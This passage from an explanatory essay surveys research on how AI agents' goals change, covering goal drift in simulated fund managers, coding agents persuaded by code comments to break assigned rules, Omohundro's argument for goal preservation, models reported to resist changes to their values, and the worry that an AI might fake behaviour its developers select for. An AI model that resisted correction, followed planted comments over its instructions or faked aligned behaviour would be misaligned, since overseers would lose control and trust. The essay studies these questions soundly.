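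## How do goals change once formed?

A language model's goals can change while its weights stay fixed, because they also depend on its instructions, the record of what it has done so far and any notes it keeps. People's goals change too, sometimes because people have thought about them.

New behaviour doesn't always mean a new goal. If the robot on the nine-cell floor takes a different route to the charger because someone has moved a wall, its goal is the same. If it starts driving to the ramp when it could reach the charger, its goal may have changed, or it may have made a mistake, which it should correct once it has better information.

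### Means that become ends

In *Choosing Ends* (2008, first published in 1994), the philosopher David Schmidtz considers a writer who cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job. If he still wants to write after he retires, writing has become a final goal.

AI researchers worry about a version of this called *intrinsification*, in which a system permanently adopts as a goal something that was only a means, such as making money. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes milder cases in today's agents. One agent keeps searching for information it already has, and another, which checks answers, rejects ones that are good enough. But these agents may just have misjudged what the task needs.

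Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of intrinsification in language models that managed a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The model had to notice when the fund reached that size, return to its original goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

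The longer the models had pursued profit, the worse they did at switching back. GPT-4o mini did badly after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, some with 64 such steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. Most models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking steps with a meaningless message of the same length. This mostly reduced the problem, so the models had not just lost track of an instruction given long before. In another version, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. The models did worse as the number of random strings increased. Since these strings couldn't have taught the models to prefer profit, the models may have been continuing a pattern. Arike and colleagues call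 this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

When the researchers also added messages in favour of profit and asked GPT-4o mini what its goal was, it usually gave the wrong one. It may have adopted a new goal, or it may have inferred one from a long record of its own trading. Either way, the result resembles a habit more than the writer's love of writing.

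### Drift under pressure

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. In a second experiment, Arike and colleagues gave the models one goal for 30 steps and sent them messages that favoured a competing one without directly telling them to change goals. A model told to maximise profit might receive emails from investors worried about pollution, and then good news about the fund once it began to buy cleaner stocks.

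The drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the stated goal the model's "one and only goal". Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a human fund manager would also pay attention to what investors wanted.

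*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With explicit instructions and the same kind of pressure, these models showed almost no drift. The researchers then had each one take over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B continued to drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but often failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal.

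When the older model's record also included a temporary goal pursued for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks. A model can therefore resist persuasion and still follow a bad precedent. This matters for groups of agents because one agent often continues work that another began.

The effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues also had models order the queue in a simulated emergency room. The models were instructed to put insured patients first but faced pressure to put the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini returned to the instructed order. The researchers suggest that this task was simpler, though it also involved values, and a model may already favor some values over others.

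### Drift towards older goals

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's existing values affect the direction of drift. Coding agents completed 12 tasks in a row while following a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required them to pass on user records without removing personal details. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about privacy law.

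GPT-5 mini followed a rule that favoured more useful data over privacy when no comments argued against it, but broke the rule almost every time when comments argued for privacy. When the researchers reversed the experiment, so that the rule protected privacy and the comments argued for more useful data, GPT-5 mini hardly ever broke the rule. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, did break the privacy rule when it saw those comments. In another experiment, the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task.

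Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more readily towards values they already hold strongly. If so, the agent is returning to a goal from training that its instructions had overridden, rather than forming a new one. But the code comments may not have been equally persuasive in both directions, because a legal warning is a better reason to break a rule than a complaint about lost accuracy. An agent might also take an official-looking notice in the code as a newer instruction from its employer.

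### Goals in written memory

An agent's notes can protect its goal as well as change it. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, says that keeping the main goal explicitly in memory makes an agent less likely to choose actions that make sense locally but lead away from that goal. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how notes can distort a goal. Each time an agent summarises its notes, it loses some detail, and the errors can accumulate. "The user prefers trains when they cost about the same" might become "the user prefers trains" and eventually "never book flights".

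An accurate memory can also cause errors if the agent applies it too widely. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost. They then gave the models professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories worsened the settings the models chose for their tools in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

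Some agents can edit a description of their own values. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where water was scarce. Each had a fixed original profile and a current one that it could revise after recording enough important memories. One study ran all 25 characters three times, varying how much memory was needed to trigger reflection. A character revised its profile in only 8 of the 75 cases. In a longer study, 27 of the 111 moral rules that characters added were about self-deception. One was "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

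The prompt showed each character both profiles and asked whether it had changed, which may have encouraged this kind of language. Ng and colleagues stress that a revised profile doesn't show that a character's values or behaviour have changed.

Written values can affect an agent's behaviour. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions while following a short statement of values. On one contest problem, each of the ten runs in which it was told to value openness to change scored higher than any of the ten in which it was told to value caution and tradition. The two groups of runs also settled on different search methods.

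When the researchers let the agents on this problem rewrite their values, the gap between the best and worst sets of values shrank to about a third of its original size. The adventurous agents did worse than before and the cautious ones did better. Most of the rewrites turned general values into much longer statements full of advice specific to the task.

### Can reasoning produce a new final goal?

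These changes came from habit, pressure or an edited file. Philosophers have long asked whether an agent could also adopt a new final goal because it had good reason to. On the view associated with David Hume, it could not. You can learn by reasoning what is true and what leads to what, but this moves you only if you already want something. If you ask why someone goes to work, and then why they want the money, you eventually reach something they want for its own sake, which no further goal justifies. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Bertrand Russell wrote that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends."

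Schmidtz replies that we can have the goal of acquiring a final goal. He calls this a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery. His example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants a career. She settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake.

Schmidtz answers the objection that being a surgeon is then only a means to having a career by separating the reason for *choosing* a goal from the reason for *pursuing* it. If Kate had become a surgeon for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason to continue. But her teenage goal of settling on a career disappears because she has achieved it, and her reasons for being a surgeon remain. She also doesn't have to will the new attitude into existence, since people often grow into a commitment gradually.

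A follower of Hume can accept all this and still point out that Kate's choice served something she already wanted. Schmidtz traces that want to a more general one, finding something to live for, and that one to survival. People who have something to live for are more likely to survive, and survival then matters to them as a means to what they live for. The goals now form a circle in which each has a reason. He compares the original desire to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind.

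The circle does show that a final goal can eventually be justified. But it can't start without some desire that did not come from reasoning, and it would justify many different careers equally well. Schmidtz has shown that someone can rationally acquire a final goal, and this is compatible with a modest version of Hume's view.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard makes the more ambitious claim that people can act on a reason they know they only partly understand. Her example is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet act on the music's full value, because she doesn't hear it. She also isn't there just for the grade, since a good grade would disappoint her if the music still left her cold. Callard says the value the student is learning to see will make full sense of her effort.

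The best reply is that the student already has a suitable desire, which is to hear whatever music lovers hear. She studies to satisfy it, just as someone might dig up a buried chest to find whatever is in it. This explains why she enrols, but it explains less convincingly what happens next, because her idea of success changes as she learns. Unlike someone digging for a chest, who can recognise it from the start, she may realise only later that what she first took for appreciation was just enjoying the tunes.

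An autotelic agent has something like a maieutic end, a goal of acquiring other goals, because its designers gave it a drive to find them. But Kate remains a surgeon, while agents of the kind Gershman proposes drop a goal once they have mastered it.

Richardson (1994) also argues that people can determine their final goals rationally. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* describes one method: making a vague goal more specific in whatever way best fits one's other goals. For example, someone who wants both a good family life and a successful career might decide that success doesn't require constant travel.

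### Value systematisation

An agent could also fit its goals together by replacing many of them with one. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to physicists' discovery that Newton's mechanics is a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare.

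The process involves a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, or preserving the values one already has. Utilitarians accept some conclusions that conflict with their original intuitions in return for a theory that gives clear answers in new cases. Ngo worries that an AI system might make a similar exchange. If it valued emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy, it might come to see both only as ways of gaining influence over people. The process could also turn out well. A system that valued obedience and human morality might come to aim at what people would want under ideal conditions.

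An agent might not systematise its values at all. It could leave them as they are and, when two conflict, act on whichever is stronger at the time. Ngo says that people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food, and expects that AI systems may systematise less than people do. He also describes an opposite process, *value concretisation*. If a system that values resources trains only where money is available, it may end up valuing just money. Liang and colleagues' agents look more like an example of concretisation than of systematisation, because their general values turned into advice about one task.

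Ngo's definition suggests what to look for, though he doesn't offer a ready-made test. An assistant that has learned to remind users of deadlines, fix their typing errors and tidy their files might hold three separate preferences, or it might have come to see all three tasks as ways of making users more productive.

| Test | If the preferences are separate | If productivity has replaced them |
|---|---|---|
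| A user works better without reminders | It still tends to send them | It stops |
| A user keeps opening distracting videos | It has no particular response | It tries to prevent this |
| Researchers suppress its internal representation of productivity | Little changes | All three habits weaken |

The first test would provide the strongest evidence, because the assistant would have to give up something it used to value. Ordinary generalisation could explain a good result on the second test. Researchers would also need earlier snapshots of the model to show that the three preferences came first. Without those snapshots, they couldn't rule out that the assistant might have valued productivity all along.

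### When an agent has reason to protect its goals

An agent that can foresee such a change may have a reason to prevent it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of this argument in 2008. An agent judges its options by its present goal. If it acquires a different goal, it will stop working towards the present one, which will then probably be achieved less fully. It therefore has reason to prevent the change if

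$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{goal kept}] > \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{goal changed}],$$

where $V$ measures how well things turn out by the present goal.

Suppose a robot's goal is for a warehouse to ship as many crates as possible this week. If left alone, the robot will ship 100. If its owners reprogram it on Wednesday to sweep floors, it will have shipped only 40, so it has a reason to resist. But if another robot will ship the remaining 60, it has no reason to resist. And if resisting would get it switched off on Monday after 20 crates, more crates will ship if it cooperates.

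The argument also fails for goals that matter to the agent only while it has them. Schmidtz imagines Ulysses expecting the Sirens' song to change what he wants. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast if the song will take away his desire to survive, but if it will only take away his desire for broccoli, he can plan to eat something else.

Sometimes adopting a new goal serves an old one better than pursuing the old one directly. Schmidtz mentions that someone might be healthier if they ate broccoli for its taste instead of for their health. Kate and Callard's student both have goals that they can achieve only by coming to value something new, so protecting their current goals from change would stop them from achieving those goals.

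The argument also assumes that the agent considers its future goals when it acts. Some evidence suggests that language models can do this. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to stop developers from changing their values, although nobody had told them to.

Continuing with an old goal is weaker evidence that a model is protecting it. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. Deliberately protecting a goal should take more reasoning, so the standard version was probably just repeating what it had done before.

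## Does every emergent goal depend on a designer's choice?

Every artificial agent's goals may depend at least partly on a designer's choices. The curious robot on the nine-cell floor learned to seek the ramp without being told to, but someone had written its reward for learning and put the ramp there. If the robot had evolved instead, someone would have written the rule for which robots survived.

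### The regress

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that an agent whose reward function comes from an engineer has no standard of success of its own. Giving it curiosity or empowerment doesn't change this, because such drives "merely replace one human-designed objective with another".

Each attempt to remove the designer moves the choice somewhere else. On this argument, an "emergent" goal still depends on a designer's choices, but they are harder to trace. If an engineer deletes the formula for curiosity and lets robots evolve their own rewards, the goals depend on the rule for copying robots. If the engineer deletes that rule too, and copies any robot whose battery still has charge, the goals depend on how fast batteries drain and where the chargers are. If a language model invents the goals, they depend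 on how people trained and prompted the model. A designer can leave the outcome, the drive, the environment or the selection rule unspecified, but the goal then depends on the others.

Every artificial agent described so far would have had different goals, or none, without some designer's choices. But a goal can depend on a choice without being determined by it, just as deciding to roll a die doesn't determine which number comes up. So we need to know how much of a goal's content the designer's choices determine.

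### Can every goal be written as a reward?

The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If so, a designer could have written any goal that emerges, which may tempt people to treat all goals as if a designer had written them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. It proves that a reward depending only on the current step can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

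| Condition | What it requires | A goal that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, prefer one or be indifferent | Serve both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | Any goal with circular preferences |
| Independence | A preference for A over B survives mixing each with the same chance of C | Make as many trips as possible with at most a 10% risk of a fall |
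| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any chance of C, however small |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference between them but not reverse it | In the evening, use whichever charger you did not use in the morning |

The failure of independence is the least obvious. Suppose a robot can make ten trips up the ramp at high speed, with a 20% risk of a fall, or four trips at low speed with no risk. Its limit on the risk of a fall is 10%, so it prefers to go slowly. Now suppose it will first toss a coin and stay parked if the coin lands tails. Going fast after heads now gives an average of five trips and a 10% risk, which is within the limit, while going slowly gives an average of two trips. The robot now prefers to go fast, although the coin added the same chance of staying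 parked to both options.

The fifth condition is Bowling and colleagues' own. If $h$ is a history and $t$ is a step placed before it, their theorem gives each history a utility $u$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the first step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Multiplying by $\gamma(t)$ can never turn a worse evening into a better one, so no such reward expresses the goal of alternating between chargers. One of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples has the same structure. A designer can get round the problem by including the morning's charger in the description of the robot's state.

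*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that researchers should be open to other ways of describing goals, since a single number can't express goods that an agent can't compare. Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things violate two of the conditions. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit violates independence, as the robot does. They also say that evolution violates completeness, because nothing ranks grass above or below grasshoppers. That seems true of evolution as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular grasshopper has options it can't compare.

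None of this tells us who wrote a goal, so the regress doesn't depend on whether the reward hypothesis is true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any fixed policy maximises some reward, such as one that gives +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for anything else. A robot that circles the floor because of a faulty wheel therefore maximises a reward for circling, although nobody wrote one. Engineers also write goals that fail the conditions, such as limits on risk.

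### Rewards that selection finds

A designer who doesn't want to write a reward can search for one. Singh and colleagues define the best reward function for a given kind of agent as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right].$$

Here $h$ is the history of an agent that learns only from reward $r$ in an environment drawn at random from some set. The fitness function $F$ scores that whole history, and $r$ may be quite different from $F$.

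In their thirst simulation, selection for eating favoured a penalty for thirst. In another, it favoured something more like play. The researchers put two boxes in corners of a grid. When an agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent could eat any food inside only during that step. There was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent did during that time could raise its fitness.

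The researchers compared about 54,000 reward functions. Under the best one, a hungry agent received −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so it was better off opening boxes even when they were empty. It learned to open them during the first half of its life and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on eating had to discover at that point that opening boxes led to food.

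The researchers' choices determined the goal of opening boxes, even though they never wrote a reward for it. They wrote the fitness function, put the food in boxes, and let rewards depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes. They then tried every reward on their list and kept the best.

Animal curiosity may also come from outside the animal, though from evolution rather than a designer. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review evidence that hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and that monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children begin exploring too soon after birth to have learned that it leads to food. The researchers conclude that the motive evolved because exploring helped animals reproduce. They think rewards for exploring and for eating differ only in how directly they relate to reproductive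 success.

### A clock instead of a reward

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) removes rewards and scores altogether. In its simulation, a body moves around a virtual dish containing food, and a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers helps steer it. The controller has a clock that it can't observe and that runs twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body.

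The clock makes a large difference to survival. If a controller would last 100 steps away from food, one that spends a share $p$ of its time near food lasts

$$\frac{100}{1 - 0.95p}$$

steps. That is about 190 steps if it spends half its time there and 2,000 if it never leaves. Controllers that live longer are available for copying more often, so they tend to leave more descendants.

Shkolnikov also programmed a weak push that moved the body towards an estimate of where the food was. In the first of three simulated worlds, selection favoured controllers that pushed backwards almost constantly. The body then moved too slowly for its heading to change, and the two pushes together held it just inside the zone around the food. This strategy needed no sensors, although a hand-built controller that used them did better.

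Shkolnikov then made the estimate out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked well. In three runs, the share of time spent near food rose from 0.034 in the starting population to 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856, compared with 0.405 for the best constant push and 0.674 for a hand-built sensing controller. When time near food no longer affected the clock, the evolved controllers stayed below the constant push's 0.405.

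In the third world, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right signals from the food sensor after the controllers had learned to use them. Populations that could still mutate recovered in all three runs, while frozen populations, which could no longer mutate, spent less than 1% of their time near food. In a separate test, Shkolnikov moved the food to another source. The mutating populations spent 54% to 80% of their time there, and the frozen ones 17% to 43%.

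Shkolnikov concedes that survival acts as a fitness criterion for the population, and claims only that no controller received a goal for its behaviour. This is correct, but it makes the experiment weak evidence against the regress. The clock favours time near food almost as directly as awarding a point for every step there would. When the clock was not linked to food, the controllers did much worse, and when the food moved, evolving populations followed it. The designer's rule therefore largely determined the goal but left the means open. Shkolnikov also limited the means, responding to the backward push by building a world where it would not be enough.

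### The same rules, opposite rewards

A simulation of predators and prey in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) gives stronger evidence that a goal's content can arise without a designer choosing it. Its agents have no task score either. They gain energy by eating and spend it by moving and staying alive. Those with little energy are more likely to die, and those with plenty can reproduce. Newborns inherit their parent's reward function with small random changes but have to learn all their behaviour from scratch.

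Leaving out some fixed scaling factors, an agent's reward at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + w_{\text{act}}\,f + w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}},$$

where $n$ is the amount eaten, $f$ is the effort of moving, and the last two terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are. Each weight $w$ starts near zero and can evolve in either direction.

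Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with different random numbers. Eating became rewarding in every run, as expected. Seeing a predator usually became unpleasant for prey, which the researchers interpret as fear, but in two of the five runs it became rewarding. Prey in those two runs also evolved a strong reward for being near one another, and the researchers suggest that living in groups may have made it less necessary for individuals to avoid predators. In another run, two families of prey coexisted. One stayed in larger groups, while the other turned away from predators more sharply.

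The designers made the same choices in all five runs, so those choices can't explain why seeing a predator was rewarding in some and unpleasant in others. The choices did affect the odds of fear evolving. Fear was stronger when predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, and it did not evolve towards stationary pits that drained energy. The designers also limited what could evolve. Prey could acquire a liking for predators but not for walls, because no term in the reward referred to walls.

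A defender of the regress might reply that if the designers didn't determine the goal, chance did, and that a goal determined by chance is no more the agent's own than one the designers chose. That may be right, but a defender who says this concedes that the designers did not choose the goal.

### Language models that write the goals

Kanagawa and Doya's agents could only adjust four weights. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, allowed a much wider range of goals by having language models write reward functions as computer programs. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, keep a population of pairs, each consisting of a reward program and a policy that has learned from it. One generation works like this:

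1. Train a new policy on each new reward program.
2. Test every policy under every reward program in the population.
3. Keep a pair only if its policy does better than all the others at its own reward, and better than random behaviour.
4. Ask a language model, the Planner, to study the results, choose up to three surviving parents for each new program and describe what to try next.
5. Ask a second model, the Mutator, to write the program.

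The second step produces a *cross-fitness matrix*. Suppose three robots on the nine-cell floor have learned from rewards for staying in corners, for height and for movement. The researchers rescale each column so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Policy | Under the corner reward | Under the height reward | Under the movement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to stay in corners | 1 | 0 | 0 |
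| Learned to gain height | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned to move | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The second robot runs up and down the ramp so fast that it also beats the third at movement. The third pair therefore does not survive, while the first two do if they also beat random behaviour. A reward can thus disappear even though some policy in the population does very well at it.

The matrix also provides a measure of diversity. Each row $f_i$ is a profile of what one policy is good at, and the distance between two profiles is

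$$1 - \frac{f_i \cdot f_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\,\lVert f_j \rVert}.$$

This is 0 for profiles with the same proportions and 1 for profiles with no strengths in common. The three distances in the example are about 1, 0.68 and 0.10, which average 0.59.

Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats three times in each of four environments, one with playing cards and three with simulated moving bodies. Its average final diversity was 0.3825, compared with 0.2180 for a version without the Planner and 0.1552 for a version that wrote each new reward independently. However, the scores don't share a common scale, because each version was measured against the rewards it had produced.

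In a second, fairer test, the researchers trained a program for each version to switch between 15 of that version's final policies on ten new card tasks. After 10,000 practice episodes, the program using Habitats' policies won 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The programs using the other two versions' policies won 53% and 47%. The goals Habitats found therefore seem to have produced a more useful range of skills, at least with cards.

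Some goals were unusual. One simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards after the Planner proposed it, while others crawled or jumped up and down. In the card environment, early rewards favoured simple ascending order, and later ones combined patterns with prime numbers and divisibility. In one run, a generalist policy eliminated several specialists, but the Planner's later proposals restored the variety.

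No person wrote a reward for galloping backwards, but the researchers did tell the models what kind of thing to aim for. In their prompt, they asked for "interesting and diverse behaviors", called each environment a playground, and gave examples such as hoarding cards or hopping as high as possible. This guided the models much as the persona file guided the island agents by describing them as curious. The researchers also showed the Planner the diversity score and told it to try radical changes when that score was low while the policies were doing well, so it is unsurprising that the Planner raised diversity.

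The choice of language model also affected diversity, which reached 0.80 in the card environment with Gemini 4 Argon, more than twice the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Habitats, a program still defines exactly what each policy is rewarded for, but a language model specifies the goals instead of people, and its proposals reflect its training and instructions.

### How much each design settled

These systems all depend on designers, but to different degrees.

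| System | What the designers wrote | What formed | What the design left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' boxes | A fitness function, boxes and a list of possible rewards | A reward for opening boxes | Almost nothing, because the search tried the whole list |
| Shkolnikov's dish | A clock that slows near food, and a weak push | Staying near food | Mainly the means |
| Kanagawa and Doya's prey | Rules for energy, birth and death, and four reward terms | Avoidance of predators or attraction to them | The direction of some rewards |
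| Bolouri and colleagues' Habitats | A survival rule, four environments and prompts | Galloping backwards, arranging prime numbers | The particular goals, which a language model filled in |

We can measure this dependence by running the same design again, which shows how much it leaves open, or by changing one part, which shows how much that part contributes. Repeated runs showed that Shkolnikov's rule fixed its goal far more firmly than Kanagawa and Doya's rules did, while changing parts showed that both designs mattered. So there is a designer behind every one of these goals, as the regress implies, but that doesn't mean the designer chose the goal or could have predicted it.

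### Where the comparison with biological evolution breaks down

The regress also threatens human goals, if natural selection counts as a kind of designer. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping capsule. For four centuries the robot will have to find energy and escape dangers without help from its maker, but its only reason for existing is to keep the sleeper alive. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett again suggests that people are in a similar position, as survival machines for their genes.

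Dennett rejects his opponents' view that human thoughts have meaning in their own right while a machine's states have only the meaning that people give them. He argues that if an outside origin were enough to make a goal unreal, evolution would make human goals unreal too. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a machine's goals just because it had a maker, but natural selection still differs from a designer in important ways.

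Natural selection has no designer who can reject a successful strategy because it isn't what they intended. By contrast, Shkolnikov could decide that the backward push wasn't the kind of solution the experiment was meant to produce, and change the experiment's world.

Nobody wrote down a fixed fitness function for natural evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly adjusting animals' rewards towards whatever raises their fitness, with no clear fixed point at which the process would stop. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, chose a fitness function and a set of environments, so their search had a best reward to find. Kanagawa and Doya's prey and predators are closer to natural evolution because each species is part of the other's environment, but the researchers still decided how much energy a meal provides and allowed at most 450 prey and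 50 predators.

Hamidi and Deacon think the deepest difference is that organisms maintain themselves. They trace an animal's rewards to the need to keep variables such as temperature within safe limits, and trace those limits to evolution. But evolution can't be the final explanation, because it requires things that already survive and reproduce. They propose that the explanation ends in chemistry, with a process called *autogenesis*. In the simplest version, one set of reactions produces catalysts that speed up the production of more catalysts. A by-product assembles into a container that keeps the catalysts from drifting apart. Either process alone would soon use up the conditions it needs, but together they can rebuild the whole after damage. Such a system can succeed or fail at staying intact, and no designer has to set that standard.

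Shkolnikov's controllers have nothing comparable. Their clock is a number in a program, and nothing they do keeps the computer running. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they have not shown how autogenesis could give rise to an evolutionary process in a brain, and they regard autogenesis as necessary but not sufficient for explaining human agency.

Their proposal also weakens the regress. They say engineers might be able to produce such a mechanism. An engineered version would maintain itself just as a natural one does, so by their standard it would have a goal of its own, even though a designer had chosen its parts. If so, tracing a goal back to a designer doesn't show that it belongs to the designer rather than the agent.

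## Are self-formed goals safer or more dangerous than assigned ones?

An agent that forms its own goals could still endanger the people around it. Those who favour self-formed goals mostly point to the failures of assigned ones. Their opponents reply that goals nobody wrote are harder to predict, check and correct. Both sides rely more on arguments and analogies than on experiments, because researchers have rarely compared the harm done by similar agents with self-formed and assigned goals.

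### The case for leaving goals unwritten

Anyone who writes down a goal has to foresee the ways an agent might satisfy it. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) imagine a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to drafting laws, which people work hard to get round when they have enough to gain. They doubt that anyone can formally define right and wrong behaviour without listing every case.

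*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving an agent a list of human values is no easier. Someone has to choose the values, and that person may not represent everybody. A short list leaves too much to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. People's values also change, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions.

But an agent can exploit a written drive too, as in the noisy television example. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers can build the wrong values into a process that generates goals, and the process will then keep favouring results they didn't want. So the failures of written goals are a reason to prefer self-formed ones only if a good drive is easier to write than a good outcome. That may be true for exploring a maze, but there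 is no obvious reason to expect it for looking after people.

A second argument is that exploration without a fixed target finds things that planning misses. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman made this case in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), and Edward Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that such open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. A discovery can be a stepping stone to something nobody was looking for at the time. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of deep neural networks, whose potential was unclear to AI researchers for many years. If the field had funded only the most promising method, it might have abandoned them. *Is this machine playing?* cites the mid-jump throw, which the island's designers hadn't known about, as a small example.

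Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may share. The first will probably discover more, including better weapons. The comparison is a good argument that open-ended agents will be capable, but it doesn't show that they will be safe.

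The most optimistic argument is that agents forming their goals among people, or among other agents, might come to share human values. Ecoffet and colleagues note that this would be more likely if moral rules are objective truths that a capable agent could work out, though philosophers disagree about whether they are. Sheth and colleagues discuss a related view, that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, but reply that coordination isn't evidence of safety, since a group can also amplify its members' failures. The attack on Hugging Face is an example of agents coordinating well while doing harm.

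### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what an experimenter hopes to get, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents come to want. An engineer training an image classifier both hopes for accuracy and rewards it. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence by rewarding survival is only guessing that rewarding survival will produce intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this person to the regulator of an economy, who can set the rules but not choose the products.

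They look to biology for evidence of how much control such a person could have. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and damaged the country's wildlife. The foxes are also an easy case, because breeders could see which ones were tame and a fox presumably doesn't act tame in order to be selected, whereas a capable AI system might fake the behavior its developers are selecting for.

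Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that a gap between incentives and desires can be good. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people came to care about justice, love and creativity, and can question the desires they were born with. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from people escaping evolution's incentives. An AI system fixed on a flawed objective might be more dangerous than one able to see that the objective was pointless. For instance, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips might turn everything it could reach into paperclips.

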